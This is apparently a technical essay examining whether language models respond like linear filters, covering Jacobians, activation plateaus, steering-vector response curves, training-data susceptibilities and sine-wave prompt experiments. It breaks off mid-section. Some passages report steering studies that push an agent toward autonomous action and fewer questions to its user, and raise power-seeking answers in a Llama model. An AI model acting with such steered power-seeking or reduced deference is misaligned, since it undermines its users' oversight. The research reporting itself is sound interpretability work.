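Coherence is 1 if all the responses point the same way and 0 if they cancel. An LTI filter has a coherence of 1 for every push that produces a response, but one filter may not be enough even when coherence is 1. For example, responses of 1 and 3 have a coherence of 1, although the gain differs by a factor of three.

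Ostrow and colleagues measured coherence only in toy models. In one task, the previous token determined whether a symbol's meaning stayed the same or was reversed. When both cases were equally common, the ideal predictor had a coherence of 0. A two-layer transformer trained on the task had a much higher coherence, and Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing that does not depend on context. The same measurement on a large language model would show how much the response to a small perturbation changes direction between texts.

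In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) report more agreement between inputs. They computed the Jacobian at each layer of Gemma-2-2B for 50 inputs and scored the similarity of the main directions in each pair of Jacobians from 0 to 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where it was around 0.5 for prompts about the same concept.

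They conclude that one fixed matrix per layer is a good enough model for designing a controller. Because the matrices differ between layers, this is a linear time-varying model, with layers as the time steps. It covers only the vector at the last token, so it does not describe how one token affects another.

A similarity of 0.8 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Skifstad and colleagues' score is based on the directions in which a Jacobian produces output and the strength of each, but not on the inputs that cause them. Suppose one matrix responds only to a push along the first axis, another responds only to a push along the second, and both produce the same output. They would score 1 even though a push along either axis affects only one of them. Two matrices with exactly opposite outputs would also score 1.

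### Exact reconstruction of one output

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reports a linear system that reproduces a language model's output almost perfectly, which sounds like a much stronger result. The method has four steps.

1. Run the model on a text and record every attention weight, gate value and normalisation factor.
2. Hold those numbers fixed. The rest of the model only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds the results.
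3. Compute the Jacobian of this frozen model, which gives one matrix for each input token.
4. Multiply each token's vector by its matrix and add up the products.

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the paper, reports that this sum matched the output vector of Qwen 3 14B with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The earlier version gives errors of about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. The error shrinks with increasing precision as rounding error would, so the reconstruction itself is exact. The reconstruction requires linear layers without constant offsets, which many open models have.

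The result resembles a filter in that it is a sum of separate contributions, one from each token. But the matrices depend on the whole text, so changing one word changes the matrices for the other words too. Golden calls the model "pointwise" linear and says that the matrices are accurate only for the input that produced them, not for nearby inputs.

Freezing a gate and taking the tangent can give different linear models of the same function. For example, x² can be written as the input x multiplied by a gate whose value is also x. At an input of 3, freezing the gate gives the model 3x, whose slope is 3. The slope of x² at that input is 6, and its tangent line is 6x − 9.

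| Input | Real output | Frozen gate | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| −3 | 9 | −9 | −27 |

The frozen model is exact at 3 but predicts only half of the change from 3 to 3.1. A smaller step does not help, because the frozen gate leaves out half of the slope. In a transformer, the frozen matrices similarly leave out the effect of a changed token on the attention weights. Normalisation is a more extreme case, because doubling a vector does not change its normalised form, but the frozen model predicts that it will double.

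The ordinary Jacobian, by contrast, predicts small changes well, but multiplying it by the input does not reproduce the output. In the example, 6 times 3 is 18, but the output is 9. Golden found that in language models, too, the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the real output.

Exact reconstruction at one input is not evidence that a model is close to linear, because for any system and any nonzero input, some matrix maps that input to the observed output. Golden's matrices are more informative than an arbitrary matrix that fits, because they come from the model's own gates and attention weights. They are useful for studying how the model produced a particular output, but predicting the output for a new text requires new matrices, which can only be computed by running the model on that text.

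### Where the linear range ends

The ordinary Jacobian predicts a single layer's response well over a modest range of perturbations. Patrawala and colleagues took the vector that one layer had added to the residual stream, multiplied it by α, and added the result to the next layer's input. The Jacobian predicted the next layer's response with an error of about 5% when α was between −0.1 and 0.1. These errors can build up across the dozens of layers in a whole model.

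Larger changes can also have a nearly linear effect if few layers follow them. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez ran GPT-2 on pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", and took the difference between the two vectors at the last token after layer 10. They added this difference, at various strengths, to the run on the first prompt, with only one layer left after the change. A gradient from the unmodified run predicted how far the logits shifted from the first capital to the second, with a small median error over 20 pairs.

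Changes near the start of the network have a different effect. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the vector at the last token after an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the network in six models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Small rotations had almost no effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. They call this range of small rotations an activation plateau.

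On a plateau, the response to very small changes can still be proportional. The slope there may just be low, in which case a filter fitted on the plateau would predict the effects of small changes correctly but badly underestimate those of large ones. Cancellation between layers may contribute to the low slope. Patrawala and colleagues found that when many of the strongest parts of one layer's contribution changed, the next layer's response was close to −1 times the change, which would almost cancel it.

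The end of the plateau depends on the direction of the push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim estimated directions for concepts such as gender and wealth by subtracting average activations for contrasting prompts. They then compared pushes along one concept direction with pushes along a mixture of two, and described the boundary of the plateau by

|a|^p + |b|^p = 1

where a and b are the parts of the push along the two directions, each divided by the amount that ends the plateau on its own. If only the overall size of the push mattered, after this rescaling, p would be 2. Random directions gave a p of about 2, while the median for concept directions was 2.3.

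The departure from p = 2 is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger than a push along one direction to end the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this departure as a sign that models suppress noise while preserving meaningful directions, but note that plateaus could also come from a more general robustness to small disturbances.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) examined the same effect by moving gradually from one prompt's activations to another's after the first layer. The output hardly changed for most of the path, then changed sharply at a boundary. A path typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of gates switched sign along it. Golden's frozen matrices could therefore change considerably while the output stays almost the same.

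Models with random weights did not have these regions. The boundaries appeared during training and became sharper with more training and in larger models. When a boundary is sharper, the slope inside a region predicts less well what happens beyond the boundary, and the experimenter can't tell from the slope alone how far away the boundary is.

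## Responses to steering vectors and to shifts in training data

A steering vector is a fixed vector that experimenters add to a model's residual stream to shift its behaviour. They usually compute it by taking the model's average activation on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that don't. They usually add it at every token, which makes it a constant input, unlike a pulse, which disturbs only one token. A filter's settled response to a constant input is that input multiplied by the filter's static gain.

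The static gain contains almost no information about timing. The earlier example filter, with the impulse response (1, 0.5, 0.25), has the same static gain as one that multiplies each input by 1.75. An experimenter could tell them apart by switching on a constant input of 1 and recording the output at every step, because the differences between successive outputs are the impulse response. Steering experiments usually record only one result at the end, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, so they don't capture this timing.

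Some experiments apply a steering vector only at the last token of the prompt and read the model's next-token prediction from that same position, so they involve no delay.

### The curve of behaviour against strength

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. Let m(x, α) be a measure of behaviour on prompt x, such as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The steering curve is the average of m over many prompts, plotted against α. For a filter it is a straight line:

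M(α) = M(0) + kα

The slope k is the gain for this vector and this measure. A straight line is evidence that the response scales along one direction, but it isn't evidence of additivity, which would take two different vectors to test, or of time invariance.

### Evidence for a straight line

The broadest evidence on whether responses change linearly with steering strength comes from *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026). They built steering vectors for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the models' average ratings on a moral questionnaire at seven strengths, from −20% to 20% of the typical length of an activation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the ratings (R² ≥ 0.90).

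That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yu and colleagues used the same threshold to choose which layer to steer. They tried every layer, kept those with a positive slope, a significant fit and an R² of at least 0.90, and picked the steepest. The 68 successes therefore show only that nearly every combination had at least one layer with a fairly straight curve, and a typical layer may not have one.

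A response curve can also bend visibly and still have an R² of 0.90 for a straight-line fit. Suppose the response to a push of relative size ρ is tanh(10ρ). At the seven strengths in the study, a straight line fits this curve with an R² of 0.94. Yet doubling the push from 10% to 20% increases the response by only 27%, whereas a filter's response would double. Some of the measured curves were straighter than this, with an R² above 0.97 for three of the five concerns in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

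The slopes depended heavily on the model's training. Mistral-7B's average slope across the concerns was 0.13 before instruction tuning and 2.62 after. In the Qwen models, tuning reduced the slope by a factor of roughly two to four. A gain measured on one version of a model is therefore a poor predictor of the next version's gain.

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a linear prediction across directions instead of strengths. They took 14 directions, running from the one that best separates examples with and without a concept to the plain difference between the two averages. They set the size of each push so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. Their prediction assumes that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects behaviour. If a push has size a and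 makes an angle θ with the mean difference, its effect relative to that of the mean difference is

(a / a_mean) cos θ

where a_mean is the size of the push along the mean difference itself. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of three models and two concepts. The table gives three of the six, with the predicted effect before the measured one.

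| Direction of the push | Truthfulness, Qwen | Truthfulness, Gemma | Sentiment, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the best separating direction | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.79 |
| In between | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 1.03 / 1.42 |
| Near the mean difference | 1.11 / 1.12 | 0.58 / 1.03 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
| Correlation across all 14 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The correlation doesn't measure errors of scale. In Gemma, the measured effects were about twice the predicted ones, though the two were still correlated. These errors aren't evidence against linearity, because a linear system can also respond to the part of the push perpendicular to the mean difference, which the prediction ignores. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that this part affects sentiment in Qwen and Llama.

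All of these comparisons held the side effect at one small size, so they provide little evidence about scaling. Sadeghi and Becker also read their results at a quarter to four times that size, which allows a rough check. Because the side effect grows with the square of steering strength when the strength is small, this range covers about a fourfold change in strength. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction near the best separator kept 61% to 72% of the mean difference's effect across the range. The ratio would be constant if both effects were proportional to strength, but also if both departed from proportionality in the same way.

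The experiment also showed that a direction can predict a behaviour well and still have a low gain. The best separating directions distinguished true answers from false ones with near-perfect accuracy, but steering along them had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's answers. An experimenter has to measure the gain by steering the model along the direction, because predictive accuracy does not determine it.

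### Curves that bend, jump or only fall

The clearest evidence against a linear response comes from *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, March 2026). Yap steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model working as an agent. Yap built the steering vectors with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each vector targeted one trait, such as autonomy or persistence. The agent could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help, and Yap counted these actions across 50 scenarios at each setting.

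The table shows the results for the autonomy vector. The third column extends the change between strengths 0 and 1 in a straight line.

| Strength | Independent actions per scenario | Straight-line prediction | Questions to the user | Scenarios with no action at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.46 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.12 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 2.04 | 0.02 | 36% |
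| 5 | 0.00 | 3.20 | 0.00 | 100% |

Independent actions increase up to a steering strength of 2, level off, and fall to zero by 5, where the linear prediction is highest. Questions to the user also seem to increase before they fall, although the increase at strength 1 could be due to chance.

The vector for eagerness to use tools produced a more abrupt change. At a strength of 2, the agent took no action in 58% of scenarios, which was worse than without steering. At 3, that share fell to 26%, and the agent began searching the web compulsively. The vectors for persistence and willingness to take risks mainly suppressed behaviour. At higher strengths, the agent asked fewer questions but did not reliably do more on its own.

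A curve that only falls could in principle be a straight line with a negative slope, but it has to flatten eventually because the agent can't ask fewer than zero questions. Any count or probability has limits like this, whatever happens inside the network.

### A rare test of timing

Yap also varied when the vector was active. At a strength of 2, the autonomy vector raised independent actions from 0.30 to 1.16 when it was active only while the model read its prompt. When it was active only while the model generated text, the figure was 0.32, with no detectable change. Yap concludes that the model decides whether to ask or act as it reads the prompt, then carries that decision forward in its state. Three quarters of this model's layers are recurrent, but establishing whether the recurrence is the cause would require the same test on an ordinary transformer.

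The difference between reading and generating is hard to reconcile with time invariance. However, the comparison is confounded because the two phases contain different numbers of tokens and the prompt comes earlier relative to the actions.

The same data allow a test of additivity. Reading and generating can serve as the two inputs of a paired-pulse test, with the discrepancy D calculated as before. With the vector active in both phases, the agent took 2.10 independent actions, so

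D = 2.10 − 1.16 − 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.92

For a filter, D would be zero. At a strength of 1, however, D is −0.28. These are averages of small, highly variable counts over 50 scenarios, so the result at strength 2 only weakly suggests that the two phases interact.

### Steering along a curve

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a curved push changes behaviour better than a single straight one, using Llama and Phi models with under 5 billion parameters. Their method has four steps.

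1. Map each activation into a new space whose coordinates include products of the original ones.
2. Take a step in that space from the average of one class of examples towards the average of the other.
3. Map the result back to an ordinary activation.
4. Add back the part of the original activation that the mapping lost.

A step of fixed size in the new space becomes a push whose size and direction depend on the activation it starts from.

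Curved steering did better than straight steering in seven of eight multiple-choice comparisons. It raised the probability of power-seeking answers in the Llama model by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. In the Phi model, it raised the probability of answers that accept human correction by 93.4 points, compared with 2.1. In open-ended writing, straight steering scored higher in four of the eight comparisons, curved steering in three, and one was a tie. For rudeness in the Llama model, straight steering gained 85.7 points on a 100-point scale and curved steering gained 26.1.

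These gains are evidence that one direction does not suit every activation. When Raval and colleagues divided the activations for one behaviour into clusters, the best steering vector for each cluster differed considerably from the best one overall. The gains are weaker evidence about the shape of the steering curve, because a model could respond in exact proportion to small pushes at every activation and still need a different direction at each, just as a nonlinear system has a different linearisation at each operating point.

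### Prompts that move the wrong way

The average response to a steering vector can be exactly linear in steering strength even if it describes many prompts badly. Suppose the response has a slope of 2 for two prompts and −1 for a third. A linear fit to the average has a slope of 1 and an R² of exactly 1, but it predicts the wrong direction of change for the third prompt.

Braun (2025) found something close to this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The study covers 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour of Llama 2-7B-Chat, and summarises each set by the slope of a line through the average logit difference at seven steering strengths. Steering worked on average for most sets, but it moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Where it is 50%, the sign of the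 slope doesn't help predict which way steering will move the model on the next prompt.

Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but had similar average effects. Whichever kind of training prompt was used, the vectors moved between 29% and 43% of prompts the wrong way.

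Agreement among the training examples did predict reliability. Each pair of examples gives one activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel. In the most reliable sets, the average length of a difference was about twice the length of the steering vector, and in the least reliable it was more than four times. The inverse, the steering vector's length divided by the average length of a difference, is the same kind of ratio as the context coherence of Ostrow and colleagues. It was about 0.5 for the most reliable sets and below 0.25 for the least reliable.

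Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that moving a prompt's activation to one that expresses a concept changes several overlapping concepts at once. In their theory, a general steering vector always differs somewhat from the ideal direction for a particular prompt. This difference may strengthen the target concept or a competing one. An experimenter can estimate the size of the difference but not which concept it will strengthen, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector.

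A simpler possible explanation is that the gradient of the output differs between prompts. For a small push α along the vector v, the output on prompt x changes by about α times g_x · v, where g_x is the gradient for that prompt. This product can be positive for one prompt and negative for another even if each response is exactly proportional to α. Prompts that move the wrong way are therefore evidence against using one gain for all prompts, but not against a linear response within each prompt. Reversing the vector would help test for linearity within a prompt, because a linear response to −v must be equal in size and opposite in direction to the response to +v.

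### How the results fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the range of steering strengths tested. Yu and colleagues stopped at 20% of the activation's length because stronger steering damaged the models. Within that range, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. At 40%, one model lost 5.2 points. Yap increased the strength until the agent stopped acting. But the difference in range can't explain all of the disagreement, because Yap's curve for tool use jumps before the agent stops acting.

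How smooth the response looks also depends on which output is measured. Yu and colleagues calculated an expected rating from the probabilities of the possible answers, which changes smoothly even when the most likely answer stays the same. Yap counted an agent's actions across up to five turns. Each action requires the model to pick specific tokens, and earlier choices change the context for later ones, so a small, smooth change in the logits can cause a sudden change in the count.

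Averaging over prompts can make abrupt changes look linear. If the model switches from "no" to "yes" on ten prompts at strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the share of "yes" answers rises in a straight line from 10% to 100%, although no single prompt responds in proportion to the strength. An average of straight lines is always straight, so the bends in Yap's averages, where they exceed the noise, must come from individual scenarios that respond nonlinearly. The straight averages in the other studies don't show how individual prompts respond.

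For small steering vectors, a fixed gain models the average score across prompts reasonably well. The gain must be measured separately for each model, layer and behaviour, and it does not reliably predict the effect on any single prompt.

### Shifts in the training data

Steering changes a model's activations. Another kind of linear response is the effect that a small change in the training data would have on the trained network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, call the size of this effect a susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to a weak field.

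The input is the share h of new data in the mixture. If q is the original distribution of text and q′ is another, such as computer code, the new mixture is (1 − h)q + hq′. The output is the average of some quantity φ(w) over a probability distribution on the network's weights w. This distribution favours weights with a low loss:

p_h(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_h(w)) π(w)

Here L_h is the average loss on the mixture, n is the number of training examples, β controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and π is a prior distribution on the weights. The response to a small h follows in four steps.

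1. The loss on a mixture is the mixture of the losses, so L_h = L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old.
2. The average of φ is a ratio. The numerator is the integral of φ(w) exp(−nβ L_h(w)) π(w) over all weights, and the denominator is the same integral without φ.
3. Differentiating an exponential with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ ΔL. At h = 0, the quotient rule therefore gives −nβ (⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩), where angle brackets stand for averages over the original distribution of weights.
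4. The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The formula uses only the original distribution of weights, so one can predict the effect of adding code to the data without retraining. One samples weights from that distribution and checks whether φ tends to be high where the loss on code is relatively low.

Suppose the weights have just two equally likely settings. In the first, φ is 1 and ΔL is 0.2. In the second, φ is 3 and ΔL is −0.2. The average of φ is 2, the covariance is −0.2 and the susceptibility is 0.2. If nβ is 100, replacing 0.1% of the data should raise the average by 100 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.02, to 2.02, which matches the exact answer to two decimal places. For a 10% replacement, the linear formula predicts an average of 4, which is impossible because φ is never above 3. The exact answer is 2.96.

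For small enough shifts in training data, scaling and additivity follow mathematically because covariance is linear in ΔL. The first-order effect of adding both code and legal text is therefore the sum of their separate effects. Experiments are needed to determine how large a shift can be before this stops holding.

### What susceptibilities found

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads. For each head, φ measures how much the loss rises when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. The researchers sampled weights near the trained ones by taking training steps with added noise, then estimated the covariance from the samples. They did this for whole datasets and for individual tokens, where the loss on one token replaced the loss on the new data. Once a head's average is subtracted,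 a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

The result is a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. Its main patterns separated heads that perform induction, the copying behaviour described earlier, from heads that handle common short sequences of tokens. The values correlated very little with the loss on each token or with the effect of removing a head, so they contain information that those simpler measures do not. These findings support using susceptibilities to find structure. Testing the predicted size of a response would require training a network on the altered data and measuring the change.

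Researchers later extended the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities, of which 259 (50.8%) matched features from sparse autoencoders. Agreement between two different methods makes it more likely that the matching clusters are real. The other clusters could reflect structure that the autoencoders missed, or they could be artifacts of the clustering method.

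The inverse use of susceptibilities is called patterning. Instead of predicting the effect of a given change in the data, researchers choose the effect they want and solve for the data. If X is the table of susceptibilities and h is now a list of small shifts, one for each row, the predicted changes in the heads are

change ≈ nβ Xᵀ h

and patterning solves this equation for h. Some changes are much harder to produce than others. In the second layer of the 3-million-parameter model, one pattern shared across the heads explains 99.14% of the variation in the standardised table, and the next explains 0.39%. The square root of their ratio is about 16. Changing the heads along the second pattern would therefore take a shift in the data about 16 times as large as an equal change along the first, and larger shifts are more likely to leave the linear range.

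Susceptibilities describe a linear response, but they have no time axis, so they don't give an impulse response. The calculation compares two distributions of weights, one for each mixture of data, and leaves out how training gets from one to the other. The result is equivalent to a filter's static gain. To measure an impulse response, an experimenter would need to alter the data for a few steps of training, restore the original mixture, and record φ at every step afterwards. Testing time invariance would require repeating this at different stages of training.

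## Language models driven by sinusoidal prompts

Engineers often measure a filter's frequency response by sending in sine waves of different frequencies. Wang (2025) applied this procedure to language models answering maths problems in *MathBode*, and reports that most of the models act like low-pass filters, with gain that declines and lag that grows as the input changes faster. But the models appear to have answered each prompt in a fresh context. If so, they had no memory of earlier inputs and couldn't have lagged behind them.

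### The experiment

Each problem contains one number, p, that changes from prompt to prompt:

p_t = p_0 + ε sin(ωt + φ_0)

Each sweep has 64 prompts, across which a parameter p varies sinusoidally through 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 full cycles. In one family of problems, p is the coefficient in an equation such as px + 3 = 27 and varies slightly around 4. The model replies with a single number. Wang set the temperature to 0, so the model picks the most likely token at every step.

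1. Fit the model's answers with a constant plus a sin(ωt) + b cos(ωt).
2. Calculate the amplitude of the fitted wave, √(a² + b²), and its phase, the angle whose tangent is b/a.
3. Do the same for the exact answers.
4. Divide the model's amplitude by the exact one to get the gain G, and subtract the exact phase from the model's to get the phase error.

A perfect solver has a gain of 1 and a phase error of 0. This gain compares the model's answers with the exact answers, whereas a filter's gain compares its output with its input. The model's gain also ignores constant errors, so a model whose answers were all too high by 5 would score perfectly.

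The table shows the mean gain error, |G − 1|, followed by the mean size of the phase error, for sweeps of 4 and 8 cycles.

| Problem | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 | Mixtral 8×7B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar triangles: s × p | 0.000 / 0.00° | 0.000 / 0.00° | 0.000 / 0.00° | 0.110 / 0.05° | 0.000 / 0.00° |
| One equation: px + b = c | 0.002 / 0.02° | 0.003 / 0.01° | 0.312 / 1.02° | 0.313 / 0.56° | 0.009 / 0.03° |
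| Ratio: p/(p + k) | 0.002 / 0.01° | 0.010 / 0.01° | 0.087 / 0.38° | 5.059 / 58.42° | 0.005 / 0.01° |
| Two equations, two unknowns | 0.188 / 26.38° | 0.308 / 7.38° | 4.714 / 4.49° | 0.622 / 42.40° | 1.453 / 2.61° |
| Compound interest: A(1 + p)ⁿ | 0.051 / 4.47° | 6.819 / 0.24° | 6.512 / 3.54° | 8.418 / 0.04° | 0.323 / 2.97° |

On similar triangles, which only require multiplying a length by p, four of the five models had near-perfect gain. On compound interest, the mean gain error was 0.051 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 6.819 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's answers must have moved far too much, because gain can't be negative and a response that is too small therefore has an error of at most 1.

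Fairly ordinary arithmetic mistakes can produce gain errors of this size. At 5% interest, 1,000 grows to 2,653 in 20 years, and at 5.1% it grows to 2,704. The exact answer changes by only 51, so if a model's mistake rose and fell with the interest rate by about 13% of the total, the gain error would be near 6.8. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make far fewer such mistakes.

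Wang uses the sine wave as a "controlled probe" and explicitly does not assume that the models are LTI. To look for nonlinearity, Wang also fits a wave at twice the input frequency and divides its amplitude by that of the wave at the input frequency. This ratio was highest for compound interest and pairs of equations. Some of it comes from the mathematics of the problems. For example, the solution of px + 3 = 27 is 24/p, so if p varies sinusoidally by 5% either side of 4, even a perfect solver has a ratio of 0.025. Calculating the ratio for the exact answers would provide a baseline.

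### Describing functions

A describing function extends the frequency response to nonlinear systems. The experimenter sends in a sine wave of amplitude ε and keeps only the part of the output at the same frequency, called the first harmonic. The describing function is the gain and phase shift from the input wave to that harmonic. For an LTI filter, it equals the frequency response and does not depend on ε. For the sign function, the first harmonic has an amplitude of 4/π (about 1.27) for any ε, so the gain is about 1.27/ε.

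Wang's gain is the size of the model's describing function divided by that of the exact solution, because both have the same input.

Now suppose that the output depends only on the present input, so that y = f(p) for some function f. Let θ be the position in the cycle, ωt + φ_0. The coefficients of sin θ and cos θ in the first harmonic are then

a = (1/π) ∫ f(p_0 + ε sin θ) sin θ dθ

b = (1/π) ∫ f(p_0 + ε sin θ) cos θ dθ

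with both integrals taken over one full cycle.

1. The sine has the same value at θ and at 180° − θ, once on the way up and once on the way down. The input is therefore the same at both points, and so is f.
2. The cosine has opposite signs at those two points. Their contributions to b cancel, so b = 0.
3. The first harmonic is therefore a sin θ. It is exactly in phase with the input if a is positive and exactly in antiphase if a is negative.
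4. The frequency ω does not appear in the formula for a. The gain can depend on p_0 and ε, but not on how fast the input changes.

The solution 24/p falls as p rises, so it is in antiphase with p. A model that solves the equation correctly is also in antiphase with p, so its phase error is zero.

The earlier example filter with A = 0.5 has memory, so at 8 cycles per 64 steps it loses 32% of its static gain and its output lags by 29°. On compound interest, GPT-4o and Mixtral had enormous gain errors but phase errors of only 0.24° and 0.04°. A wrong formula with no memory would produce that pattern.

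### Frequency without memory

The design of the *MathBode* (2025) dataset implies a fresh context for every prompt. Each row contains one complete problem, and the dataset card describes its text as "the full prompt text to be sent to the model". If the software sends only that text, the model cannot see the ninth prompt when it answers the tenth.

The experimenter could then shuffle the 64 prompts, collect the answers and put them back in order without changing the result. Time enters the analysis only when the experimenter fits a curve to the answers. A phase error may therefore be evidence of wrong answers, but it can't be evidence that the model was slow to respond.

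Wang motivates the method with research showing that transformers use sine and cosine features to do arithmetic. Those features depend on a number's value, so they are no reason to expect an answer to depend on how quickly the number changes between separate prompts.

The measured gain can still vary with frequency, because the proof above uses every point on the wave and a sweep samples only some of them. With a start phase of zero, a sweep of 16 cycles repeats p_0, p_0 + ε, p_0 and p_0 − ε, so it contains only three distinct values. Each faster sweep reuses some of the prompts from the slower ones.

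Getting a single prompt wrong can therefore make a model look like a low-pass filter. Suppose the correct answer is p itself, and the model answers correctly except at the peak, where it answers p_0. A sweep with k cycles reaches its peak k times in 64 prompts, so the fitted gain is 1 − k/32, which falls as k increases.

| Cycles per sweep | Different numbers in the sweep | Prompts at the peak | Fitted gain |
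|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 3 | 16 | 0.50 |

This model has no memory and always gives the same answer to a given number. The gain falls only because the number it gets wrong makes up a larger share of the faster sweeps. Comparing the answers to identical prompts from different sweeps would show how much of Wang's low-pass pattern arises this way.

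### What the start phase does

Wang's full design repeats each sweep with start phases of 120° and 240°. Because the fit uses sin(ωt) and cos(ωt), a start phase of 120° adds 120° to the phase of both the model's answers and the exact ones, so subtracting one phase from the other removes the added 120°.

The start phase also changes which numbers the sweep contains. With a start phase of zero, every sampled point θ has its mirror image, 180° − θ, in the same sweep, so the cosine terms cancel exactly and a memoryless model has a phase error of 0° or 180°. With a start phase of 120°, the mirror images are missing, so the cancellation can be incomplete. The missing points are all in the sweep that starts at 240°, which contains the same numbers in the opposite order. Any phase error a memoryless model has in one sweep therefore appears in the other with the opposite sign.

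For example, suppose the correct answer is x, a sine wave of amplitude 1, and the model answers x³. From 1 to 8 cycles, the gain is 0.75 and the phase error is zero at all three start phases. At 16 cycles, the results are:

| Start phase | Fitted gain | Phase error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0° |
| 120° | 0.66 | 19° lag |
| 240° | 0.66 | 19° lead |

The cause is aliasing. Cubing a wave of 16 cycles creates a wave of 48 cycles, which can't be distinguished from one of 16 cycles in a sequence of 64 values.

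A real delay would appear as a lag at both start phases, so comparing the signs of the phase errors would distinguish it from this effect, but Wang's averages discard the signs. In the example, the average size of the phase error is 13°, although the signed errors average to zero. Wang warns of aliasing at 16 cycles and ranks the models on 4 and 8 cycles instead. That works for smooth errors like the cube, but a model that fails on a few specific numbers can produce aliasing at those frequencies too.

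Large phase errors could also come from sweeps in antiphase. Mixtral's average phase error of 58° on the ratio problems is close to the 60° that would result if a third of its sweeps were in antiphase and the rest had no phase error. Random variation in the answers to identical prompts could also cause large phase errors.

### Waves inside one context

Some researchers have placed the whole wave inside a single context, where attention can connect one step to another. Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, built a filter into small transformers by replacing each query q_t with

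q_t + γ(q_t − q_(t−1))

This is an exact LTI filter with a gain of 1 for a constant input and 1 + 2γ at the highest frequency. Maitra then sent sine waves along the token positions of a trained attention head. The measured response had a correlation of 0.94 with the theoretical curve.

The theoretical argument for this test is incomplete. Maitra proves that small changes to the query have a linear effect if the keys and values stay fixed, and concludes that a sine-wave input must produce a sine-wave output of the same frequency. This conclusion also requires time invariance, which the proof does not establish. The test uses the wave for both the queries and the keys, so the proof's assumption that the keys stay fixed does not hold.

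As in the steering experiments, the correlation can be high even when the predicted gain is far off. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) reports a similar test with γ = 0.6, for which the theoretical power gain at the highest frequency is 4.84. The raw attention scores had a correlation of 0.998 with the theory, but their measured value at that frequency was 76. After the softmax step, which turns the scores into weights, the correlation was 0.956 and the value was 2.16. In both cases the filter roughly predicts the shape of the curve but not the size of the response.

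*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes experiments in which Chronos-Bolt, a transformer that predicts how a series of numbers will continue, was given the sum of a slow wave and a fast one. In a version that groups 16 consecutive values into each token, attention mainly followed the slow wave. The model preserved the fast wave when the two periods lined up, but had trouble when they did not.

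In a linear filter, the slow wave would not affect the response to the fast one, so the result suggests that additivity fails. Forecasting each wave separately and comparing the sum of the forecasts with the forecast for the combined wave would test this directly.

### Measuring a real frequency response

A frequency test of a language model needs an input that varies within one conversation and a task in which earlier inputs can affect later answers. For example, the model could receive a noisy sensor reading on each turn and estimate the true value. The following design would separate the effects of memory from the sampling effects in MathBode.

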